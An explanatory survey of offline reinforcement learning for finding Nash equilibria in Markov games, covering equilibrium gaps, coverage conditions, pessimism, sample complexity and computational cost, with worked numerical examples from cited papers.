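# Learning Nash equilibria from fixed datasets: sample efficiency and computational cost

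## What does it mean to learn a Nash equilibrium from a fixed dataset?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player in a game, from which no player gains by switching alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may randomise. An equilibrium can be calculated directly if the rules and payoffs are known. Otherwise, the learner has to learn them from play, which makes the task one for reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions from experience of their consequences. In the offline form of the task, the learner has only a dataset collected earlier and cannot add to it.

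Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, give the example of a table-tennis player preparing for an opponent they have never faced. No simulator models spin, air and human limbs well enough to practise against, so the player watches old matches. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials and online teaching, where trial and error means experimenting on real patients and students.

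### Markov games

The usual model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states, m players, and a set of actions A_i for each player i. At each step, all players see the current state s and simultaneously choose actions, which form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_m). Player i then receives a reward r_i(s, a), and the game moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), so both rewards and transitions can depend on every player's action.

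A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. If the game has only one state and one step, it is a matrix game. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. In a general-sum game, the rewards can have any relation.

Unlike a matrix game, a Markov game has future states that affect the value of each action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two players, two actions each, and no immediate rewards. If both play action 0, the game moves to a state worth 10 to the first player and 0 to the second. Any other joint action leads to a state worth 0 to the first player and 10 to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the players in effect face a matrix game with payoffs of 9 and 0. Solving a Markov game means solving such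 a matrix at every state, and the entries depend on how the players will behave later.

A policy for player i (a "strategy" in game theory) gives a probability distribution over that player's actions for each state. A joint policy π consists of one policy for each player. Its value to player i, V_i(π), is player i's expected total reward from the starting state when everyone follows π. If the other players' policies, written π_−i, are fixed, they become part of player i's environment, and player i faces a single-agent problem. The best policy in that problem is player i's best response to π_−i.

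### Nash equilibrium and its looser relative

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if the players randomise independently and each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Much of the computational difficulty comes from the independence requirement, which a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) drops. One can picture a mediator who draws a joint action from some distribution and tells each player their part. The distribution is a CCE if no player would do better by deciding, before hearing the recommendation, to ignore it and play something else.

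*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-by-two game showing that players who independently follow their own parts of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) need not be at a Nash equilibrium. The row player chooses U or D and the column player chooses L or R. Both get 1 at (U, L), ½ at (D, R), and 0 otherwise. Suppose a mediator flips a fair coin to choose between (U, L) and (D, R) and tells each player which action to take. Following the advice earns each player 0.75 on average. If the row player ignored it, always playing U would earn 0.5 and always playing D would earn 0.25. The same holds for the column player by symmetry, so the coin flip is a CCE. If each player instead flips a private fair coin, their actions match only half the time and the average payoff falls to 0.375. Either player could then raise their payoff to 0.5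 by always playing U or L, respectively, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.

### The equilibrium gap

Learning from finite data gives approximate answers, so the theory needs a measure of how far a joint policy is from equilibrium. The equilibrium gap adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone:

Gap(π) = Σ_i [ max over π_i′ of V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π) ]

It is never negative, and for independent policies it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It, or a close variant, is also called NashConv, exploitability or, in two-player zero-sum games, the duality gap.

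Matching pennies is the smallest useful test. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser wants to switch, and the only equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time. Suppose the row player shows heads 60% of the time and the column player 50%. Each earns 0 on average. The row player cannot improve on that, since every choice earns 0 against an opponent who shows heads half the time. The column player can exploit the row player's mistake by always showing tails, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average of 0.2. The gap is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.

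Papers define the gap differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) sums the gains over players, as above, while *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) takes the largest single gain. The two definitions agree in the matching-pennies example because only one player has anything to gain. If the column player also shows heads 60% of the time, the row player could gain 0.16 and the column player 0.24, so the sum is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.24. With m players, the sum is at most m times the maximum. Zhang and colleagues also count only deviations within a chosen class of policies, so a player may still be able to gain by deviating outside that class when their gap is zero.

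Papers also treat time differently. Cui and Du stop the game after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Zhang and colleagues let it run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for a discount factor γ below 1, which makes the game behave as if it lasted roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Reward scales differ as well. Cui and Du allow a reward of up to 1 per step, while Anagnostides and colleagues cap each step at 1/H, so that the total is at most 1. In a ten-step game, a target gap of 0.1 is therefore 1% of the maximum total reward under the first convention and 10% under the second. Since the data needed usually grow as the inverse square of the target gap, this difference in scale alone changes the required dataset size a hundredfold.

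### What the dataset contains and what the learner cannot do

The dataset is a list of n records of the form (s, a, r, s′), where s is a state, a is the joint action the players took there, r is the rewards they all received, and s′ is the next state. In matching pennies, one record might say that row showed heads, column showed tails, row lost 1 and column won 1. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, and it may be unknown or bad. Theorists commonly assume that the records are independent draws. Real logs contain whole games, in which each record depends on the one before, but Cui and Du note that carefully choosing a subset of the records restores independence while discarding little data.

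After that, no more sampling. This rules out the two things that a learner with a simulator does all day.

An algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset cannot test new policies by playing them. It can instead give more weight to recorded games that happen to follow those policies, a method called importance sampling. Jiang and Xie show that this scales badly with the length of the game. Suppose two players have two actions each, the behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random, and the game lasts ten steps. If the new policies never randomise, a recorded joint action agrees with them one time in four, and a whole recorded game agrees with them one time in 4^10, or about a million. Methods that reuse records state by state avoid this problem, but only if the records reach the states that the new policies would visit.

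The learner also cannot watch an opponent respond to its play. Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself, needs fresh games, and Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, identify its absence as the central obstacle in competitive games. Treating the recorded opponent as fixed and learning to beat them can produce a strategy that is easy to exploit. Suppose the column player in a matching-pennies log showed heads 70% of the time. The row player's best reply is to always show heads, which earns 0.4 a round against the log. But a column player who notices will switch to tails and win every round. The log's column player and this reply together have an equilibrium gap of 1.4, whereas two players tossing fair coins have a gap of zero. Li and colleagues make the same objection to applying single-agent methods to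 each player separately.

The learner can still make progress because the rules of the game do not change when the opponent does. If the row player loses 1 at (heads, tails) in the log, the row player will lose 1 there against any opponent. So the learner can use the records to estimate the rewards and transitions for each state and joint action, and then reason about opponents who never appeared in the data. In matching pennies, one record of each of the four joint actions is enough to reconstruct the game, whatever strategies the recorded players used.

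A fixed dataset may lack the joint actions needed to confirm that a proposed policy is an equilibrium, because that requires knowing what every player would get by deviating from it, including in states that only the deviation reaches. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, judge that in large games it is generally infeasible even to verify a candidate from the data. Whether a solution can be found at all depends on coverage, meaning which states and joint actions the data include. A joint action recorded only twice can also look good by luck. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means scoring poorly recorded actions by a lower confidence bound.

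### Two separate costs

The sample complexity of an offline method is the number of records it needs to bring the equilibrium gap below a target ε with high probability. Its running time is how long the computation takes once the records have been collected.

Learning an equilibrium can take thousands of records but very little computation, even in a one-step game. Suppose two players have two actions each, and each joint action gives the row player a random payoff of 0 or 1, with unknown odds, and the column player the negative of that payoff. If the learner knows all four average payoffs to within 0.05, any equilibrium of the estimated game has a gap of at most 0.1 in the true game. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average, a little over 1,000 records of each joint action are enough for this accuracy with 95% confidence, or about 4,000 in total if the records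 are spread evenly. Halving the target gap quadruples the number of records needed. Once the averages are estimated, finding the equilibrium takes only a tiny linear program, which any laptop can solve immediately.

In larger games, computation can be a tighter limit than data. In a game with ten states, ten steps and two actions per player, a policy that never randomises makes 100 binary choices, so each player has 2^100 such policies, or about 10^30. A learner might score every one against the data and keep the best. The guarantees that Jiang and Xie derive for searches of this kind, in the single-agent case, grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, here about 69. The search therefore needs little data, but it would take far too long to run. A single agent can often avoid it by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action at each state. With several players,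 solving the game at even one state can be the bottleneck, because outside special classes computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and no polynomial-time method is known even when every payoff is known.

Theorems in this area therefore come with one of three levels of computational guarantee. An information-theoretic result, as Zhang and colleagues call their general-sum guarantee, bounds the number of samples but not the running time. An oracle-efficient algorithm runs in polynomial time if it can call a solver for some stated subproblem, such as least-squares regression over a class of functions. Jiang and Xie require that people can approximate such an oracle reasonably in practice and that it has an efficient implementation in simple cases, such as when the values fit in a table. Without those conditions, "oracle-efficient" would mean little, since one could always declare the hard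 part to be the oracle. A polynomial-time algorithm needs no oracle, but it still matters which quantities the polynomial is in. A table of joint actions for ten players with two actions each has 1,024 entries per state, and the count doubles with each added player.

Many of the faster methods use no-regret learning, which *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews. A player chooses an action each round, and the regret is how much higher the average payoff per round would have been with the best single action in hindsight. Simple rules drive regret towards zero against any opponent. One of them, exponential weights, shifts probability towards actions that have had high payoffs so far. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, Hartline's bound on its expected regret is about 0.017 per round.

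If every player has vanishing regret, the empirical distribution of joint actions approaches a CCE, even if the players' actions never settle down. For example, suppose two matching-pennies players take turns switching to whichever action would now win. They cycle through the four joint actions forever, but neither has any regret over a full cycle, because always playing heads or always playing tails would also have earned 0. In the offline setting, these rounds are simulated using values estimated from the dataset, so running more of them takes more computation but no more data. Outside two-player zero-sum games, however, the resulting CCE can be some distance from a Nash equilibrium, as the game with the mediator's coin showed.

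## What can one agent learn from a fixed dataset, and at what computational cost?

With one player, the equilibrium gap has a single term, the extra reward the best policy would earn over the proposed one. No opponent can respond and PPAD-hardness does not arise, so the remaining difficulty comes from the data. The single-agent results therefore show how much of the difficulty in games comes from learning offline and how much comes from the other players.

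### Distribution shift and coverage

An offline agent learns from data collected by a behaviour policy, but a new policy leads to different states, some of which may hardly appear in that data. Theorists call this mismatch distribution shift. A spam filter usually avoids it because the email it sorts is the same kind that it trained on.

They measure it with a ratio. Suppose the optimal policy spends 10% of its steps taking a certain action in a certain state, while only 1% of the records show that action there. The ratio is 10. The largest such ratio is the coefficient C*:

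C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / d_b(s, a)

Here d* is how often the optimal policy visits each state and action, and d_b is how often each appears in the data. C* equals 1 if the optimal policy produced the data, and it is infinite if the optimal policy ever takes an action missing from the data. A dataset with a finite C* has single-policy coverage. Games need a stricter condition, unilateral coverage. The next section explains this condition and uses the same symbol for it.

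Older analyses required a bounded ratio for every policy the agent might consider. Jiang and Xie show how strict this requirement is with a tree-shaped game in which every sequence of actions leads to its own final state. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 final states. In any dataset, some final state has at most 1/1,024 of the last-step records, so the policy that reaches it has a ratio of at least 1,024. Under single-policy coverage, the data only need to cover one good path.

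### Pessimism

Suppose the log of a one-step problem with rewards of 0 or 1 contains action A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action B twice, with an average of 1.0. An agent that picks the action with the highest average would choose B based on only two records. An action whose true average is only 0.3 will produce two 1s in two tries 9% of the time. If the log contains ten such actions, each tried twice, at least one of them will have a perfect record 61% of the time, so the agent would choose a bad action more often than not.

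A pessimistic agent instead ranks actions by their lower confidence bounds, here the average minus a bonus that shrinks as records accumulate. With a bonus of 1/√n for n records, A scores 0.6 − 0.032 = 0.568 and B scores 1.0 − 0.707 = 0.293, so the agent chooses A. The term "bonus" comes from online learning, where the same quantity is added to the average to encourage the learner to try actions it has rarely taken. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound for any one action exceeds its true average with probability at most 13.5%. Proofs use a somewhat larger bonus so that all the bounds hold at once with high probability.

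The agent loses at most twice the bonus of the best action, even if the data on every other action is poor. The chosen action's true average is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound because the agent chose the action with the highest one. The best action's lower bound is in turn at most two bonuses below its true average. If A is best, the loss is at most 0.063.

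If B is in fact worth 1.0, the pessimistic agent loses 0.4 and its guarantee relative to B is vacuous. Two records are too few to tell whether B is that good or its rewards were lucky. The agent still does nearly as well as A, because the argument works for any comparison action, not only the best one.

### Small state spaces

When the states fit in a table, the single-agent problem is essentially solved. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) solved it in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a method called VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds). The method first estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed each state and action. Then it works backwards from the last step. At each state, an action's score is its reward plus the estimated average value of the next state, minus a penalty, with a floor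 at zero. The highest score becomes the state's value, and the policy takes the action with that score. Rarely recorded actions get a large penalty, so the policy usually avoids them.

The size of the bonus depends on the number of records and on how much the value of the next state varies. If the likely next states are worth about the same, a few records are enough to make the bonus small.

With S states, H steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, VI-LCB brings the gap below ε with a number of recorded episodes of order

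S · C* · H³ / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues count single transitions, of which each episode has H, and so write H⁴. They also proved that no method can improve on this scaling by more than logarithmic factors. For ten states, ten steps, C* = 2 and a target gap of 1, which is 10% of the maximum total reward, the expression comes to 20,000 episodes.

That figure is only a guide to scaling. For the discounted version of the problem, the proofs give explicit constants of about 3 million in the upper bound and 1/25,088 in the lower bound. VI-LCB achieves its scaling without a minimum dataset size, whereas an earlier method achieved the same scaling only once the number of records exceeded the order of S · C* · H⁹, which for ten steps is a billion times S · C*.

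The algorithm needs little computation. One backward pass visits each combination of step, state, action and next state once, so it takes about H · S² · A operations, where A is the number of actions. In the earlier game with ten states, ten steps and two actions, that is 2,000 operations, whereas an exhaustive search would have to score 10^30 policies. The discounted version has no last step to start from, so the algorithm repeats its update until the values nearly stop changing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a million records, every value is within a millionth of its limit after 153 rounds.

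The agent can succeed even with far too few records to learn how the environment works. With 1,000 states and ten actions, the transition table has ten million entries. VI-LCB can work with inaccurate entries because it only needs a decent estimate of the average value of the next state for the actions that the optimal policy takes.

This is also why the number of actions is missing from the formula. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, so at each step only one action per state has to be well recorded. In the one-step case, suppose the optimal policy meets state s with probability d(s). By the definition of C*, at least about n · d(s)/C* of the n records show the optimal action in s, so the bonus for that action is at most about √(C*/(n · d(s))). Weighting the bonuses by d(s) and adding them over S states gives at most √(S · C*/n). Setting this equal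 to ε yields n = S · C*/ε². If the target policy spread its choices over all A actions, the sum would have S · A terms, and A would appear in the formula.

The number of actions can still matter through C*. If the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among ten actions, the best action at the starting state appears in only a tenth of the records from that state, so C* is at least 10. The saving therefore applies when the data already favour good actions. The argument fails in games because an equilibrium may require players to randomise, as both must in matching pennies.

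### Large state spaces

A table doesn't work when the states are images, because the agent will almost never see the same image twice. The usual remedy is function approximation, where the learner picks a class F of candidate functions f(s, a). Each is a guess at the total reward from taking action a in state s and following a policy π from then on. F might contain all linear functions of some features, or every function a given neural network can represent.

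Two assumptions about F recur. Realizability means that F contains the true value function Q^π. Completeness means that applying the Bellman update to any function f in F gives another function in F. The update replaces f(s, a) with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state under f.

Learning can fail without completeness. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 example for fitted-Q evaluation, a standard method that repeatedly fits a function to targets built from its own previous estimate. The estimates can diverge even with infinite data, perfect optimisation and a one-parameter class that contains the true function. A bigger network is not a reliable fix. Enlarging F cannot hurt realizability, but it can break completeness because the update may map the new functions outside the class.

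Under completeness, fitted-Q iteration (FQI), the template for deep Q-learning, only has to solve least-squares regressions. However, its guarantee requires coverage of every policy it might output. Pessimism can relax this requirement. The most obvious approach, used by pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), is to subtract a bonus at every state, as in the table. But f minus a bonus may not belong to F, and reliable error bars for each state and action are hard to get outside linear regression. PEVI's main guarantee therefore covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features.

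*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-step method that applies pessimism to whole functions instead of using bonuses.

1. **Measure the Bellman error.** For a policy π and a candidate f, compare f(s, a) in each record with the target r + γf(s′, π), where f(s′, π) is the average value that f gives to the next state when π chooses the action. Average the squared differences, then subtract the smallest average that any function f′ in F achieves on the same targets.
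2. **Form the version space.** Keep every f whose Bellman error is below a threshold of order log(|F| · |Π|)/n, where Π is the set of policies under consideration and |F| and |Π| are the sizes of the two classes. The true value function then survives with high probability.
3. **Take the worst case.** Among the surviving functions, find the lowest value that any of them gives to π at the starting state.
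4. **Maximise.** Repeat this for every policy in Π and output the one with the highest worst-case value.

The subtraction in step 1 removes noise. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, without discounting. The action's value is 0.5, so the correct function misses the target by 0.5 on every record and has a squared error of 0.25. A wrong function that valued the action and both next states at 0.5 would have no error on these records. With plenty of data, the best f′ also has an error of 0.25 on the correct function's targets, so the subtraction leaves the correct function with zero error. Completeness guarantees that F contains a good enough f′ for the subtraction to work.

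Steps 2 and 3 generalise the lower confidence bound. If F contains all functions and the threshold is 1/1,002, the worst-case values in the example with 1,000 records of A and two of B are 0.568 for A and 0.293 for B, the same as before.

The three-line argument also carries over. The learned policy's shortfall against any comparison policy is at most of order √(C · log(|F| · |Π|)/n), times factors for the horizon and the reward scale, where C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy alone. C can be much smaller than the ratio of visits, because it depends only on whether functions with small Bellman error on the data also have small error where the comparison policy goes. If a policy in Π produced the data, C is 1 for that policy, so the learned policy is never much worse than the behaviour policy, however narrow the data. For linear classes with d features and few actions,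 the method's guarantee needs about d times fewer records than the existing one for PEVI.

The result is information-theoretic because step 4 enumerates the policies. A later section covers BCEL, a method for games that starts from the same version-space construction.

### What oracle efficiency costs

Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration), which replaces the search with T rounds of evaluation and improvement. It begins with the policy π₁ that chooses all actions equally often. In round t, an oracle finds the function f_t in F that minimises

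f(s₀, π_t) + λ × (Bellman error of f under π_t)

where s₀ is the starting state. The first term favours a low value for the current policy, and the second penalises disagreement with the data. PSPI then multiplies the probability of each action at each state by exp(η · f_t(s, a)) and rescales, where η sets the step size. If two actions start at even odds and f_t gives them 1.0 and 0.5, then η = 1 shifts the odds to 62 to 38. To use the result, the agent picks one of the T policies at random before each episode and sticks with it throughout.

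The update is the exponential-weights rule from no-regret learning, run separately at each state. Switching to the best action under f_t would not be safe, because f_t is the worst case for the current policy, and a different policy has a different worst case. The evaluation step therefore acts like an opponent, but exponential weights keep the average shortfall against any fixed policy to the order of √(log A/T) whatever functions the oracle returns. PSPI stores the functions f₁, …, f_T instead of a policy table and computes the action probabilities for a state when needed.

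The tradeoff is that PSPI's error bound shrinks more slowly as the number of records n grows. The information-theoretic method's error falls as n^(−1/2), while PSPI's bound falls as n^(−1/5) in general and n^(−1/3) for linear classes. Ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.001, 0.063 and 0.01, respectively, for a million records.

Part of the loss comes from the number of rounds. More rounds reduce the optimisation error, which is of order T^(−1/2). But PSPI's policy after T rounds depends on T functions from F, so the set of policies it might produce grows with T, and the statistical error grows as (T/n)^(1/3). The two errors balance at T = n^(2/5), or about 250 rounds for a million records. In a linear class, the policies all belong to one family of fixed size, so T can grow without increasing the statistical error, and only an error of order n^(−1/3) remains. The exponent is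 1/3 because the oracle applies a penalty instead of a strict threshold. If the oracle enforced the threshold exactly, the same balancing would give n^(−1/4) in general and n^(−1/2) for linear classes.

These are upper bounds, so some of the loss may come from the analysis, and Xie and colleagues left the gap as an open problem. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, avoid it in a different way. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, handles side constraints such as safety limits, and also covers ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no such constraints. It optimises the policy together with a density ratio, which is how much more often the optimal policy visits each state and action than the data do. The error falls as n^(−1/2) under single-policy coverage, but the algorithm needs additional modelling assumptions, namely a class of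 functions that contains the density ratio and a known upper bound on that ratio.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the computer must solve | Extra data to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQI | Data cover every policy it might output; completeness | Least-squares regression | 4 times |
| PEVI | Data cover one good policy; linear rewards and transitions | Linear regression with error bars | 4 times |
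| Bellman-consistent search | Data cover one good policy; realizability and completeness | Worst-case evaluation of every policy | 4 times |
| PSPI | Data cover one good policy; realizability and completeness | One worst-case evaluation per round | 32 times (8 if linear) |
| PDOCRL | Data cover one good policy; classes contain all value functions and the density ratio | Linear minimisation and no-regret updates | 4 times |

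### When the assumptions are too weak

Under some combinations of assumptions, no algorithm can learn from a reasonable amount of data, however much computation it uses. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) collects the known cases. If a linear class contains the value function of every policy and the data cover every policy, whole episodes are enough for learning, but isolated transitions are not. If the class is only guaranteed to contain one policy's value function and the data cover only that policy, even whole episodes are not enough.

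The methods in the table that work under single-policy coverage without linear dynamics need F to contain the value functions of many policies. Popular practical methods such as Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) model only the optimal value function Q*. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that realizability of Q*, single-policy coverage and completeness are not sufficient together, which had been an open question.

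Their counterexample starts with two actions, u and v. One gives reward 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random state in a large group A. The other gives reward 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random state in a large group B. The agent does not know which is which. Every state in A leads to a final state s_A, and every state in B leads to a final state s_B. At s_B, an action z gives reward 1. At s_A, z gives 0, and one of two other actions, x and y, gives 1 and the other gives −2. In the log, the behaviour policy chose u and v equally often and always finished with z. The optimal policy goes to B and plays z, so the data cover it with a ratio of at most 2.

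With perfect play both groups are worth 1, so Q* gives every state in them the same value and does not distinguish the groups. A class of four functions satisfies both realizability and completeness. But in practice an agent cannot achieve the value of 1 in group A, because the log has no data on x or y. An agent that guesses between u and v and then plays safe loses about half a point on average.

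The agent can avoid guessing either by detecting the difference Δ in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or by finding a state that appears in records of both the first and second moves, which takes about √S records. The lower bound is therefore of order (1/ε) · min{√S, 1/Δ²}. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, the agent needs on the order of a million records to choose among four functions, even for a crude target. In an ordinary problem, an agent that cannot detect a difference of Δ loses only Δ by choosing wrongly. Whole episodes help when games are short, but Liu and colleagues extend the construction so that the amount of data required can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

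This is consistent with the guarantees for Bellman-consistent pessimism, which would apply here only if F contained the value function of "always finish with z". That function is 0 throughout group A and 1 throughout group B. Since the agent does not know the split, F would need a function for every possible split, and log |F| would grow with the number of states.

Liu and colleagues add an upper bound that divides the agent's loss into estimation error, which is how uncertain the data leave Q*, and decision complexity, which is how much loss that uncertainty causes when choosing a policy. They illustrate the difference with two value functions that both fit the data. Under the first, action x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. Under the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. A common form of pessimism picks the second function, because its optimal value is lower, and plays y. If the first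 function is true, that loses 1. Playing x loses at most 0.02 under either function. Their algorithm chooses a distribution over policies to limit this kind of worst-case loss, while making allowance for models whose own optimal policy the data cover badly.

They give three conditions, each of which keeps the decision complexity small. The first is that the best action beats the runner-up by a clear margin at every state. The second, for continuous actions, is that the value falls off steeply enough around the best one. The third is that the objective includes a penalty for straying from a reference policy, in which case the data requirement is of order 1/ε², compared with the previous bound of 1/ε⁴. Completeness is one of three conditions that control the estimation error, and any of them can be combined with any of the decision conditions. Earlier work had covered two of the nine combinations,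 and one of the new ones gives the first sample guarantee for CQL outside small tables. However, the general algorithm minimises over distributions of policies against every plausible model, so this is again mainly a result about how much data is needed, not about computation.

### What "efficient" can mean

Whether a method counts as oracle-efficient depends on which oracles one allows. Ko and colleagues allow linear minimisation and no-regret updates but rule out general min-max problems. PSPI may not meet that standard, because its evaluation step minimises over f and the Bellman error subtracts a second minimum, which makes the step a min-max problem. For linear classes, the step reduces to a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Jiang and Xie consider it unclear whether the step is feasible for neural networks, and they note that practical implementations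 substitute Q-learning-style updates, which breaks the guarantee.

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, look for the weakest oracle that suffices. They study Block MDPs, in which the agent sees rich observations, such as camera images, but what happens depends on a small number of hidden states. The candidates include one-context regression, which predicts a number from a single observation, as in estimating a value function, and two-context regression, which predicts a number from a pair of observations, as in working out which action led from one image to the next.

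Under a mild condition on the function class, an oracle for two-context regression is both sufficient and necessary for an agent to explore efficiently by playing whole episodes. It is necessary in the sense that one could turn any efficient exploration algorithm into an efficient solver for two-context regression. One-context regression is too weak for this, given a standard cryptographic assumption, but it is enough if the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and try again from there.

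Rohatgi and Foster's theorems apply to agents that collect their own data, so they do not determine the weakest oracle needed to learn from a fixed dataset. The offline algorithms above suggest that the answer depends on coverage. Plain regression is enough for FQI when the data cover every policy it might output, while methods that need only one well-covered policy have harder subproblems or require stronger assumptions about the function class.

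## What must the data contain before an equilibrium can be learned?

A single agent can do well with data that cover one good policy, but data that cover one equilibrium are not enough to learn an equilibrium in a game, even with two players, two actions each and unlimited records. Cui and Du (2022) prove this with a pair of one-step games in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*

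### One dataset, two games

The row player picks a₁ or a₂ and wants a high reward. The column player picks b₁ or b₂ and wants a low one. The two games differ only in the reward for (a₂, b₁):

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1, the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), because the row player's payoff would fall to 0 by switching to a₂ and the column player would concede 0.5 by switching to b₂. In game 2, the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), because the row player's payoff would fall to 0.5 by switching and the column player would concede 1.

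Suppose the log contains (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂) equally often but never (a₂, b₁). It covers the equilibrium of either game, with a density ratio of 3, and lacks only one deviation from it. Because the rewards have no noise, a million records provide no more information than one record of each observed pair.

Any learner produces, from the log, a probability p that the row player chooses a₁ and a probability q that the column player chooses b₁. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium gap simplifies to the most the row player could earn against the column player's strategy, minus the least the column player could concede against the row player's strategy. The payoff from any single deviation bounds one of these two amounts.

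In game 1, always playing a₁ would earn the row player 0.25q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − q/4. Always playing b₁ would hold the row player to 0.25p. Therefore

Gap₁ ≥ 0.5 − (p + q)/4

In game 2, always playing a₂ would earn the row player q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 + q/4. Always playing b₂ would concede 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − p/4. Therefore

Gap₂ ≥ (p + q)/4

The two bounds add up to 0.5 for every p and q, so the gap is at least 0.25, a quarter of the reward range, in at least one of the games. The learner cannot choose p and q differently in the two games, because the log is the same in both. Randomising the output does not help, because the two gaps still add up to at least 0.5 on average. If both players flip fair coins, the gap is exactly 0.25 in both games, so 0.25 is the best guarantee any method can give.

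Pessimism does worse than the coins. The row player's worst case for the missing reward is 0 and the column player's is 1, so pessimistic players choose a₁ and b₂. The gap is then 0.5 in both games. A single agent can judge a well-recorded policy from the records of that policy alone, but a strategy in a game must be judged by its reward against the most damaging reply, which may be missing from the log. In game 2, a₂ is the right choice and earns 0.75 in the log, but the learner cannot rule out that the reply b₁ would reduce this to 0.

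Cui and Du extend the construction to any number of actions and steps, and to turn-based games. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) independently reached the same conclusion in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, using a slightly different example, for games whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

### Unilateral coverage

Since a strategy's worth depends on the replies to it, the data need to show those replies. Unilateral coverage requires the data to include everything that can happen when one player keeps to an equilibrium strategy and the other does anything at all. Write μ for the row player's strategy, ν for the column player's, and (μ*, ν*) for an equilibrium. The unilateral coefficient is

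C* = min over (μ*, ν*) of max { d(μ*, ν) / d_data , d(μ, ν*) / d_data }

As in the single-agent coefficient, each d is a visit frequency, but here it is for a state and joint action. The maximum is over every deviating strategy, step, state and joint action. Only deterministic deviations need to be checked, because any other deviation is a mixture of them. The minimum is over equilibria, so the data need to meet the condition for only one of them. C* is finite exactly when the data have unilateral coverage.

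Suppose both players have ten actions at some state and the equilibrium there does not randomise. The table compares what each condition requires.

| Condition | What the data must include | Joint actions at that state | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | One good policy | 1 of 100 | A single agent |
| Unilateral coverage | An equilibrium and every one-player deviation from it | 19 of 100 | Two-player zero-sum games |
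| Uniform coverage | Everything | 100 of 100 | Two-player zero-sum games |

C* is 19 if the data are spread evenly over the 19 joint actions and 100 if they are spread evenly over all 100, because records of irrelevant joint actions reduce the share of useful ones.

Unilateral coverage is no easier to satisfy than uniform coverage if the equilibrium mixes over every action. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time at equilibrium, so a player who deviates to "always rock" still faces all three replies. The three deviations of this kind together reach all nine joint actions, so the data must cover all nine. If the data is spread evenly over them, C* = 3, because each joint action occurs a third of the time under some deviation and a ninth of the time in the data.

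In a game with many steps, a deviation can also lead to new states. A log of chess games would have to include the positions that follow one player's blunder, with the other player's equilibrium replies and all of the blunderer's later options. It could leave out positions that arise only if both players deviate from the equilibrium. With more players, a larger share of the joint actions can be left out. For ten players with two actions each, an equilibrium that never randomises and its one-player deviations account for 11 of the 1,024 joint actions at a state.

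Under unilateral coverage, Cui and Du's algorithm brings the gap below any target ε with a number of records that is polynomial in C*, the size of the game and 1/ε. The algorithm does not need C* as an input, but a user might want to know it, and *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that checking the coverage condition requires the equilibrium one is trying to learn from the data. Uniform coverage can be checked by counting records. A later section discusses the alternative of defining coverage relative to a reference policy that is known in advance.

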